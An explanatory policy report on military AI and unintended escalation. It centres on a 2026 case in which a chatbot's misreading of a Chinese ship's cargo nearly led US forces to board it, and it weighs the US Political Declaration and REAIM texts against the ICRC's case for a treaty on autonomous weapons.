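# Unintended consequences of military AI and the case for a framework of responsibility

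## Military AI, unintended escalation and the promises states can make

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from paperwork and intelligence analysis to weapons. Armed forces want it largely because it lets them decide faster. Its mistakes are a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one because a rival government may take an error for a deliberate act, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of military systems in general. Some governments have made public promises about how they will use the technology, others want a treaty, and several major powers oppose new international limits. They disagree largely about whether promises without legal force can reduce the danger.

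### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how such an error spread. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces nearly boarded the ship because of it.

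The error began with a cargo manifest, the list of goods on board. Ynetnews, retelling the CNN story, reports that the intelligence about the manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered that intelligence into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.

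That second use may have mattered as much as the first. Military officials are used to trusting documents in the standard format, and the formatting probably removed any sign that the central claim was a chatbot's inference. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials reexamined the report, learned how the analyst had produced it and found the mistake. They halted the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

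All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which stays close to CNN's wording, attributes the boarding party to two of them, and the aircraft to one of those two and one other person, so the most alarming details come from three people. The widely quoted phrases that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" came from a single source. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. It later neither confirmed nor denied the story to the Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, saying that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

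CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed through before it reached the people planning the operation. It is also unclear what prompted the late review of the evidence. If the review was a routine step, the system had a working safeguard, though a very late one, but if it happened only because one officer had doubts, it was a matter of luck.

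One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error since AI tools had spread through the intelligence agencies. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence services use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. Meanwhile the Pentagon was pushing for more use of AI, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to give some three million military and civilian staff access to AI models.

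### Escalation that no government chose

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are matters of perception, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for one strike purely because they suited the target. Serbian leaders had not seen these missiles used in that conflict before and took the strike as a major escalation.

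Cold War strategists often pictured escalation as a ladder. The RAND study prefers the image of crossing a steep mountainside, where a climber can slip and be carried down, because states do escalate by accident but nobody falls up a ladder. Morgan made the point again in a 2012 essay for Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, writing that opponents often escalate without intending to, and sometimes without noticing.

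Unintended escalation occurs when a conflict starts or grows although no government chose that outcome. It happens in different ways, and each calls for a different safeguard.

Accidental escalation follows from a malfunction, or from an act that no authorised person meant to happen. A drone that fires on a foreign warship because its software took the ship for something else would be an example. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) worries about this in proxy wars, where autonomous systems might misidentify targets or attack a great power's forces without authorisation. (It uses the word "inadvertent" for such cases, but an attack that nobody authorised is an accident in the sense used here.)

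Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not know the other side had drawn. The RAND study's main example is the Korean War. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Officials considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the possibility. China had tried to signal that it would enter the war, but the signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed them. Its entry led to two more years of attrition. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu, the border river, had provoked China. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, much further south, so the threshold was hard to identify even with hindsight.

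Miscalculation is a deliberate act based on a false belief about the facts or the other side's intentions. The ship incident was nearly a miscalculation. Although a software error lay behind the planned boarding, it would not have been an accident, because authorised commanders would have ordered it on purpose. Inadvertence does not describe it well either, because officers planning to put armed men on a Chinese vessel can hardly have thought Beijing would be indifferent. The chatbot's error had given them a false belief about the cargo, and they were about to act on it in the ordinary way.

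It is harder to say how near this came to war. The think tank CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are historically rare. China would have had to decide how to respond to a boarding, and it had milder options than force. That is a good reason to discount the one source's phrase, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the CNAS claim covers only unauthorised wars, and leaders can authorise a war on a false belief. Escalation can also be hard to stop, as the Dutch research centre HCSS observes that it tends to sustain itself whatever its cause, since not losing becomes a goal in its own right once a crisis has begun.

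### What armed forces use AI for

The chatbot in this case answered a question about a manifest. It controlled no weapon and, as far as the accounts show, proposed no action. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns weapons that fire by themselves, so it helps to distinguish between the military uses of AI.

Analysis covers sorting, summarising and interpreting information, along with the related paperwork and logistics. It is probably the most widespread military use of AI. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. An error in analysis gives people a false picture of the situation, and they may then make a bad decision even if they reason well from it.

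A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. CNN's sources said that the use of AI in choosing targets is growing. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* quotes one of them as saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a step before it happens, will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

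Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are the most contested use of military AI, among companies as well as states. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* recounts that the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models to develop such weapons, and the government briefly banned the company.

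These uses are not sharply separated. A summary that ranks suspicious ships is close to a recommendation, and a recommendation that an officer approves in seconds is close to an autonomous attack. The uses differ in the degree of human control, meaning a person's informed and timely power to approve, change or stop a use of force. States disagree on how much control is enough. The ship incident shows why control must be informed. Humans made every decision, but until the last moment they believed the ship carried a cargo that was not there.

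### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the binding law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon and attack, whether or not AI is involved. Its modern rules on attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified that treaty, but the core rules also bind it as customary law, which develops from the settled practice of states.

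The rule of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Even when a target is lawful, proportionality prohibits commanders from launching an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off or postpone the attack once it is clear that they were wrong about the target. Additional Protocol I also requires states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare, while they are developing or acquiring it, to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

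Much of the legal constraint on military AI comes from the duty to verify. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake about a target is not automatically a violation. Acting on a machine's output without a feasible check is much harder to defend. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who led an early Pentagon project on AI for targeting, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. The duty to review weapons is narrower. It plainly covers an autonomous weapon, but it is doubtful that it covers a chatbot that summarises manifests. States also carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

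The ship case shows a further limit of humanitarian law, which protects people from the effects of war but does little to prevent a confrontation that starts with a lawful act and a false belief. Stopping a merchant ship to search it is not an attack in the legal sense. The law of naval warfare allows a state at war to visit and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. Lawyers could argue over whether a chatbot's unchecked conclusion supplies such grounds. Even if it did and the boarding was lawful, Beijing might still have answered with force.

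### Promises and duties

States that want to close gaps of this kind have several instruments, which differ in what happens when somebody breaks them.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise without legal force. Diplomats also call it a soft commitment or soft law. The main example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI have produced others. Governments can agree such texts quickly because no parliament has to ratify them. A state that breaks its promise damages its reputation and loses some of its allies' trust, but it answers to no court. The promise can still become binding within a country if the defence ministry turns it into orders for its own staff. CNN's sources described a weakness at this step, since three years after the United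 States launched its declaration, its analysts had no common rule for checking what a chatbot had told them.

Confidence-building measures are also voluntary, but they work by changing what rivals believe about each other. Examples include advance notice of military exercises and, most famously, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The RAND study suggests that such steps might succeed where threats fail, because a state cannot be deterred from crossing a line it cannot see and must first be "enlightened". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites Chris Meserole, a researcher on AI and security, who expects that if one state mistook another's AI accident for aggression, the situation would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. The paper concludes that states should set up ways of communicating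 about AI systems before they deploy autonomous weapons.

Feng (2026) reports in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, that Chinese analysts drew a similar lesson from the ship and thought the episode made cooperation between the two countries on AI safety urgent. A hotline would not have corrected the manifest, but it would have been useful after a mistaken boarding, when Washington needed Beijing to believe that the boarding was a mistake. A military convinced that it had found nuclear components would hardly have called beforehand, because that would have meant giving up surprise and perhaps revealing intelligence sources.

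A binding treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it. A state that breaks it violates international law, which entitles injured states to demand redress and, within limits, to take countermeasures. But many treaties have no inspectors or court to enforce them, and states can usually withdraw after giving notice. Treaties also take longer to negotiate than voluntary texts, especially where every participant must agree, as in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Scope matters as much as legal force. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not have covered the analyst's chatbot, while a voluntary text on all military AI could have covered it but would not have bound anyone.

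Governments take three broad positions. Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that states can adopt shared standards of responsible use now and build them into their orders and training, and that this will reduce the risks sooner than a treaty that the leading military powers may never join. Supporters of a binding treaty argue that states abandon promises under the pressure of war and competition, and that only legal prohibitions and duties can keep human control over the use of force. Opponents of new international limits argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, and that further rules would slow the states that obey them while their rivals press ahead.

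## The case for voluntary commitments to responsible use

The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. According to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), the summit resulted from the Dutch parliament's 2021 call for the government to work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. The summit ended with a four-page Call to Action on the same day that the United States launched its Political Declaration there, and neither document has legal force.

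The governments behind these texts consider them valuable in their own right. They argue that armed forces already use AI throughout their organisations, that most of this use lies outside any treaty under negotiation, and that officers need rules they can apply now. When the U.S. State Department announced the final version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), officials called the declaration's ten measures an important step in building "an international framework of responsibility".

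### Accidents, mistakes and misread signals

The sponsors worry a good deal about error. In *Lecture at the South African Institute of International Affairs*, Mallory Stewart (2023), the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the Declaration's major aim was to set standards and increase communication between states, "reducing risk of inadvertent conflict and escalation". She seems to have meant "inadvertent" broadly, since she also spoke of accidents and unintended signals that lead states to miscalculate.

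A year later her colleague Paul Dean gave a more concrete account in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). Asked about AI in maritime domain awareness, or tracking activity at sea, Dean said that countries should not buy an AI application and then use it for something it was not designed to do, because he saw "a real risk of mistake and misinterpretation". He also wanted armed forces to train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo two years later looks much like the case he had in mind, although nobody has disclosed its intended use.

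The REAIM documents contain similar warnings. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) lists unreliable systems, unclear liability and "unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force" among the concerns. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024), the South Korean foreign minister who hosted the second summit in Seoul, added the danger that a system might act against human intentions. The third summit's document, from A Coruña in Spain, lists miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation.

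All of these governments want their armed forces to use AI. The Call to Action warns that a state may fall behind militarily if it adopts AI too late, and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. The US government even expected AI to make unintended escalation less likely, because better information would help leaders make better decisions.

This is why the sponsors prefer a different kind of instrument. In *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, Hoekstra (2023) told delegates that traditional arms control was "something different" and that AI was much more about risk management. Arms control usually limits or bans objects that inspectors can count, such as warheads. In risk management, each armed force works out how its systems might fail and sets up procedures to guard against this. The Political Declaration lists such procedures.

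### The ten measures

The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration* is two pages long and lists its measures from A to J. The best guide to their purpose is *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), which goes through them one by one. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks is a law-of-war adviser to the US Army who did not.

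Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt the principles and put them into practice, so that the commitment extends beyond the foreign ministry. Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI within international law, and should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Steene and Jenks mention training and procedures for reporting violations as other possible steps.

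Measure C is meant to keep dangerous systems from entering service before anyone with real authority has reviewed them. Under it, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. The American model is a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them. Measure C does not cover use, which the Declaration leaves to other measures, and it does not define "high-consequence". A state could reasonably include a missile-defence system and exclude an office chatbot, even though the ship incident began with an analyst using a chatbot.

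Measures D, E and F concern weaknesses that people introduce while building or running a system. Under D, states should take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, for instance by race, religion or sex. Steene and Jenks defend limiting the measure to unintended bias, because armed forces might deliberately favour one branch in promotion software, and they defend minimising that bias as the goal because nobody can eliminate it completely. Measure E, against carelessness, is the vaguest of the ten because its only standard is that relevant personnel exercise "appropriate care". Measure F addresses systems whose errors nobody can trace. Under it, a state's own defence personnel should be able to examine and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system, though Steene and Jenks state that outsiders gain no such access.

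Under Measure G, states should train those who use AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits and so reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Measure H covers the problem that Dean described. Military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and engineers should build it for those uses. Steene and Jenks explain that the more loosely a system's task is defined, the more likely the system is to produce unintended results. Measure H fits a program that recognises tanks better than it fits a general-purpose chatbot, which appeals to staff mainly because they can ask it almost anything.

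Under measure I, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of their systems to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" throughout each system's working life. This is meant to catch systems that work well in trials but badly in the field, or that get worse over time. The risk is greater with software that keeps learning after release, so states should monitor it to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testing also depends on measure H, since engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for.

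Measure J addresses failures that occur despite other precautions. Under it, states should have "appropriate safeguards", such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond when a system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. Steene and Jenks compare these safeguards to the automatic systems on space rockets, which monitor the flight and can destroy the vehicle faster than a human controller could react. They add that unintended consequences may follow from lawful conduct, so the measure also covers dangers like the one in the ship incident.

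The final text includes the ability to switch a system off only as an example of a safeguard. Under the firmer February 2023 version, covered in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states were to build the ability to disengage or deactivate into their systems. An off switch is also of limited use for decision support. Once the analyst had sent out the report on the Chinese ship, switching off the chatbot would have changed nothing, and only someone who noticed the error could still have prevented its consequences.

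Six of the Declaration's ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks give a good reason for this: precautions should grow with the harm a failure could do. The Declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons, and a single standard of testing would be too strict for payroll software or too lax for weapons. But the state that judges how much testing is appropriate is also the one that wants the system in service quickly. The measures set out what states "should" do. In the commitments that follow, endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures and publish information about how they do so, though again only "appropriate information".

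The February text of the Declaration included a provision on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which DefenseScoop featured in its headline, *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The November text omitted the provision. CNAS (2024), which supported the Declaration, urged the United States to push for consensus on the nuclear norms. Dean said that the United States, Britain and France had separately promised to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans.

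### From The Hague to A Coruña

The three summits produced increasingly specific texts. Most of the 2023 Call to Action lists what its supporters recognise, acknowledge or see a need for. Its firmest parts are a promise to work to keep humans responsible for decisions involving AI, and an invitation to states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. Its main achievement was political, since both China and the United States endorsed it. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported that more than 60 countries signed and that China recommended working through the United Nations.

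The Blueprint for Action from Seoul (REAIM, 2024) was more substantive. It singled out the applications that deserve the most attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, and AI in cyber operations. It affirmed that people can never transfer responsibility to machines, and that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace a system's outputs. It also took up the question that the Declaration had dropped, calling it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

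The Spanish hosts wanted to turn these principles into "concrete, practical and realistic measures", according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *FAQs* on the summit. The summit produced the Pathways to Action in February 2026. News reports mention 20 principles, but REAIM (2026) published 21 numbered recommendations. The last is for future hosts to build closer links with industry, so reporters may have left it out.

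Five of the recommendations concern law and general practice. One is that decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, with the degree of human involvement depending on the circumstances, including training and fatigue. Another is a warning that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, with specific mention of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

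Nine are for governments to carry out at home. Staff should complete structured training before they use a system in operations. Testers should tie a system to the defined uses they have validated it for. Armed forces should keep audit trails and have ways to report incidents and learn from them. Governments might appoint an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work.

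Three more are international. The one most relevant to unintended escalation proposes voluntary confidence-building measures, including joint exercises, exchanges of information about national policies and legal reviews, and crisis-communication arrangements. The final four concern industry, universities and civil society.

The Pathways go further than the Declaration on incident reporting and crisis communication, but they are no firmer. States should "consider" crisis-communication arrangements and share information "where consistent with national security". *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an account of the summit in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, *Revista Española de Defensa*, lists "conducting risk assessments" before deployment among the measures, but the actual wording is "Consider risk assessments". The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons, which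 the Seoul text covered.

Published counts of supporters differ, partly because states kept joining after the launch. The table gives official figures where governments have published them.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60, according to the Dutch host | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, final version, November 2023 | 46 at the November launch, 54 by March 2024 | Yes | No |
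| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 on Spain's later list | No | No |

Most newspapers repeated Hoekstra's figure for The Hague, but a month later Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The November figure for the Declaration comes from the State Department's list of 45 governments plus the United States. A Pentagon article a week later gave 47, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) recorded 54 by the first meeting of endorsing states in March 2024. The Seoul figure is from the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), which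 also reported that more than 90 states took part.

The result at A Coruña was a setback for the sponsors. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says that 35 of the 85 countries attending backed the joint declaration, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The share may have been a little higher, because the Spanish defence magazine gives 85 as the number of delegations, and the foreign ministry's press release mentions that some represented international organisations. The undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now has 45 names. Eleven of them, including Ukraine, Kenya and Pakistan, had not endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. Some close American allies are missing, including all three Baltic states, which had endorsed the Declaration.

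### Why not wait for a treaty?

The simplest argument for voluntary commitments is that states can agree on them quickly. The Declaration had 46 endorsing states nine months after its launch, and four months later they were setting up three working groups. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Hoekstra compared the pace of ChatGPT with governments' record of reaching agreements and concluded that there was no time to lose. But retraining an army takes much longer than signing a declaration, and the speed of endorsement doesn't show how far states have carried out their promises.

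The breadth of voluntary commitments matters more for unintended escalation. The CCW talks concern weapons, but the U.S. State Department (2023) stressed in written answers to Breaking Defense that the military use of AI is a broader issue than autonomy in weapons. According to Steene and Jenks, the Declaration covers uses ranging from weapons and battlefield decision support to recruitment, accounting and the fusion of intelligence. The analyst's chatbot falls within that list. Voluntary texts can also include companies, which do not sign treaties. UNIDIR (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament research institute and its human rights office launched voluntary guidelines at A Coruña for firms that make military AI.

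Supporters also point out that armed forces can adopt such measures directly, through orders, training and conditions of purchase. In Spain, for example, NATO's principles of responsible use gained force through the chain of command. The chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, told the summit that Spain had adopted and expanded the principles, and that within the alliance they were "mandatory requirements" for any system employing AI.

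The Declaration's own measures came from military practice too. The measure on bias follows a Pentagon ethical principle almost word for word, and the one on senior review copies an existing directive. Armed forces can be fairly sure that the measures are workable, because at least one large military had already written them into its policies. For the same reason, the Declaration added little to what the United States had already committed to do.

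A promise without legal force has to work through reputation, and Stewart gave an example. In 2022 the United States led a campaign against missile tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris in orbit. More than 155 countries supported a UN resolution against such tests, which she thought made it harder for any state to carry one out. Public declarations, in her view, help others to act together against a state that breaks the norm. Breaches of the AI measures would be harder to detect, however, because nobody outside a defence ministry can see whether it tested a targeting program thoroughly or trained its analysts to doubt a chatbot, while anyone with the right sensors can see a cloud of debris.

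Military competition is the harder problem, and the sponsors do not deny it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". All would be safer if all showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. He thought the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. The two aims are largely compatible, because an army gains nothing from a system that misidentifies targets or misleads its own commanders. A state benefits from testing and training even if its rivals do neither, but both take time, which competing states are most reluctant to give up.

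Finally, voluntary texts may prepare the ground for binding ones. In 2023, when asked about a call by 33 Latin American and Caribbean states for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the State Department replied that negotiations were likely to fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they meant and what problem they were trying to solve. It recommended a non-binding proposal that it and several partners had put forward in the CCW to clarify how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It said states that wanted a treaty could support the proposal as an intermediate step and put it into practice immediately.

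REAIM's hosts speak of their process in much the same way. Hoekstra said in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) that his country would remain "a driving force" behind efforts to conclude international agreements, and the Spanish official who closed the third summit wanted its conclusions to enter the UN debates. Some of that has happened. The General Assembly has adopted two resolutions on AI in the military domain since the Seoul summit, and the second led to an exchange between states in Geneva in June 2026. Endorsing the Declaration has not prevented states from seeking binding rules. Austria chairs one of the Declaration's working groups and is also among the leading advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

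The record at the summits is less encouraging for this theory of gradual progress. The vaguest texts drew the most support. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN institute who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Governments that hesitate to promise risk assessments when a breach would bring only embarrassment are unlikely to accept a legally enforceable duty. Delegates said poor relations between Washington and its European allies also kept some countries from signing, so the fall in signatories is only partial evidence against the theory.

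### Does the Declaration only restate the law?

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition against autonomous weapons that campaigns for a treaty, dismissed the Declaration at once. *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the Declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks. The coalition complained that, like a Russian proposal, the Declaration offered "no new international rules".

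This is legally correct, and the Declaration's defenders agree. Steene and Jenks write that it neither changes existing obligations nor adds any. But the Declaration still asks for things the law does not require. Although Measure B largely repeats existing law, humanitarian law has no general requirement that senior officials approve a high-risk AI system, that a program have a defined purpose, or that engineers keep records their colleagues can audit. Humanitarian law's rules on attacks would not have applied to the analyst's use of the chatbot either. Measures G, H and J do apply, and they address quite closely what went wrong: staff trusted an output too readily, a general tool did a specialist's job, and there was no reliable way to catch the mistake early.

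Some of the other measures spell out what a careful commander would have to do anyway. The duty to take feasible precautions in attack is hard to fulfil with a system that nobody has tested or that its operators do not understand. Writing these measures down still has some value, because a defence ministry can make "rigorous testing" a contract condition much more easily than "feasible precautions".

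The objection is strongest on autonomous weapons, the subject the campaigners care about most. The Declaration prohibits no weapon, however autonomous, and was meant to preserve states' freedom to develop military AI. A year after its launch, when 52 governments had already committed to responsible use, Jenkins, the US under secretary of state who launched it, described it in *Meeting the 21st Century's Security Challenges Together* (2024) as a foundation for a dialogue on what "responsible" use "really means".

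## The case for a binding treaty

The campaigners who dismissed the Political Declaration want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits how armed forces use the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, has called for such rules since 2021, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. By August 2026, 130 countries had declared support for a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

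The ICRC wants to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban them all, as it explains in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

### Two bans and a set of limits

The fullest account of the proposal is the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The paper uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The weapon's sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who launched it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition does not depend on AI, and it covers landmines as well as the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship.

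The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. An armed drone whose software keeps learning after launch would be an example, because it may start attacking things it never attacked in testing.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This would rule out a drone that patrols a village and fires on anyone carrying a rifle, however reliably it recognised rifles. The ICRC's legal concern is that a person's status can change in moments. If a fighter surrenders or collapses from a wound between the launch and the strike, the law protects him from then on, but the drone may not detect the change. The ban would not cover a drone that targets tanks, although it would kill the crew, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

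All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but a treaty would restrict the types of target, the scale of force, and the area and duration of an operation. Forces could use the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off. For example, a warship could still defend itself with an automatic gun under a sailor's supervision, but no force could leave the same gun running unattended in a city for a month.

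The limit on types of target depends on the legal distinction between objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and objects that become military objectives only through their use or purpose. A civilian lorry becomes one when an army loads it with ammunition, for instance, but a stored profile of lorries does not reliably show what a lorry is carrying.

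Stop Killer Robots also wants both prohibitions and restrictions, but it puts more weight on "meaningful human control". It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The coalition complained in August that governments were so focused on compliance with existing law that they risked neglecting the wider importance of human control.

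### Machines and the decision to kill

The case is partly moral. In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Guterres repeated the point to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026.

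The argument that it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person should die applies however accurate the machine is. But it is unlikely to persuade anyone who cares only about the number of deaths and thinks that machines might reduce that number. Russia takes roughly that view of the weapons' benefits.

The ICRC also replies on practical grounds that promoters of new weapons often promise more precise and humane warfare, yet the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years have brought widespread devastation. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons because the destruction in those wars also came from ordinary bombs and commanders' decisions about what to hit. The devastation mainly shows that precise technology does not guarantee restraint.

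### Why unpredictable weapons are hard to use lawfully

The ICRC's position paper makes a legal argument that does not depend on the ethical questions. It begins with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which require people to judge each attack in its particular circumstances. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon cannot judge the individual strike, because nobody knows at launch which strike the weapon will carry out.

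The commander must therefore judge every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time. This is possible only if the range of outcomes is small. A commander can reasonably make the assessment when releasing a radar-hunting weapon for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, but not for a week over a busy port, where there are too many possibilities.

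A legal assessment is impossible for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC concludes that an autonomous weapon whose workings are opaque is potentially indiscriminate by nature.

Critics can answer that a treaty is then superfluous, much as the campaigners complained about the Political Declaration. The ICRC replies that general principles leave too much room for interpretation, and that specific rules would guide developers and spare them costly redesigns. Austria told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic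 transcript of the meeting. This is a good reply, because two governments can both accept that indiscriminate weapons are illegal and still disagree about whether a given drone is indiscriminate.

The ban on weapons aimed at people would also go further than existing law. The ICRC calls lawful use of such weapons especially difficult but does not say it is always impossible. A sentry gun in a fenced zone that no civilian can enter might be lawful now, but the treaty would forbid it.

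### Restraint under pressure

Armed forces already observe many of the restrictions the ICRC proposes. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. But the ICRC sees them loosening these limits as they develop swarms and bring AI into targeting, which gives supporters of a treaty another reason to distrust voluntary limits.

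An operator needs a radio link to supervise a drone, and an enemy can jam that link. An army that is losing drones this way has a strong reason to let them finish their attacks without supervision. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards will hardly stop it, since it can decide that a safeguard is no longer appropriate. Russia told the September meeting that states should choose their own forms of human control. A treaty would take part of that choice away. New Zealand argued there that binding rules would establish common obligations and "provide a durable framework".

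States also leave treaties under pressure. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that European states had recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of threats from Russia. But they had to leave openly, whereas a defence ministry can relax a voluntary rule without telling anybody.

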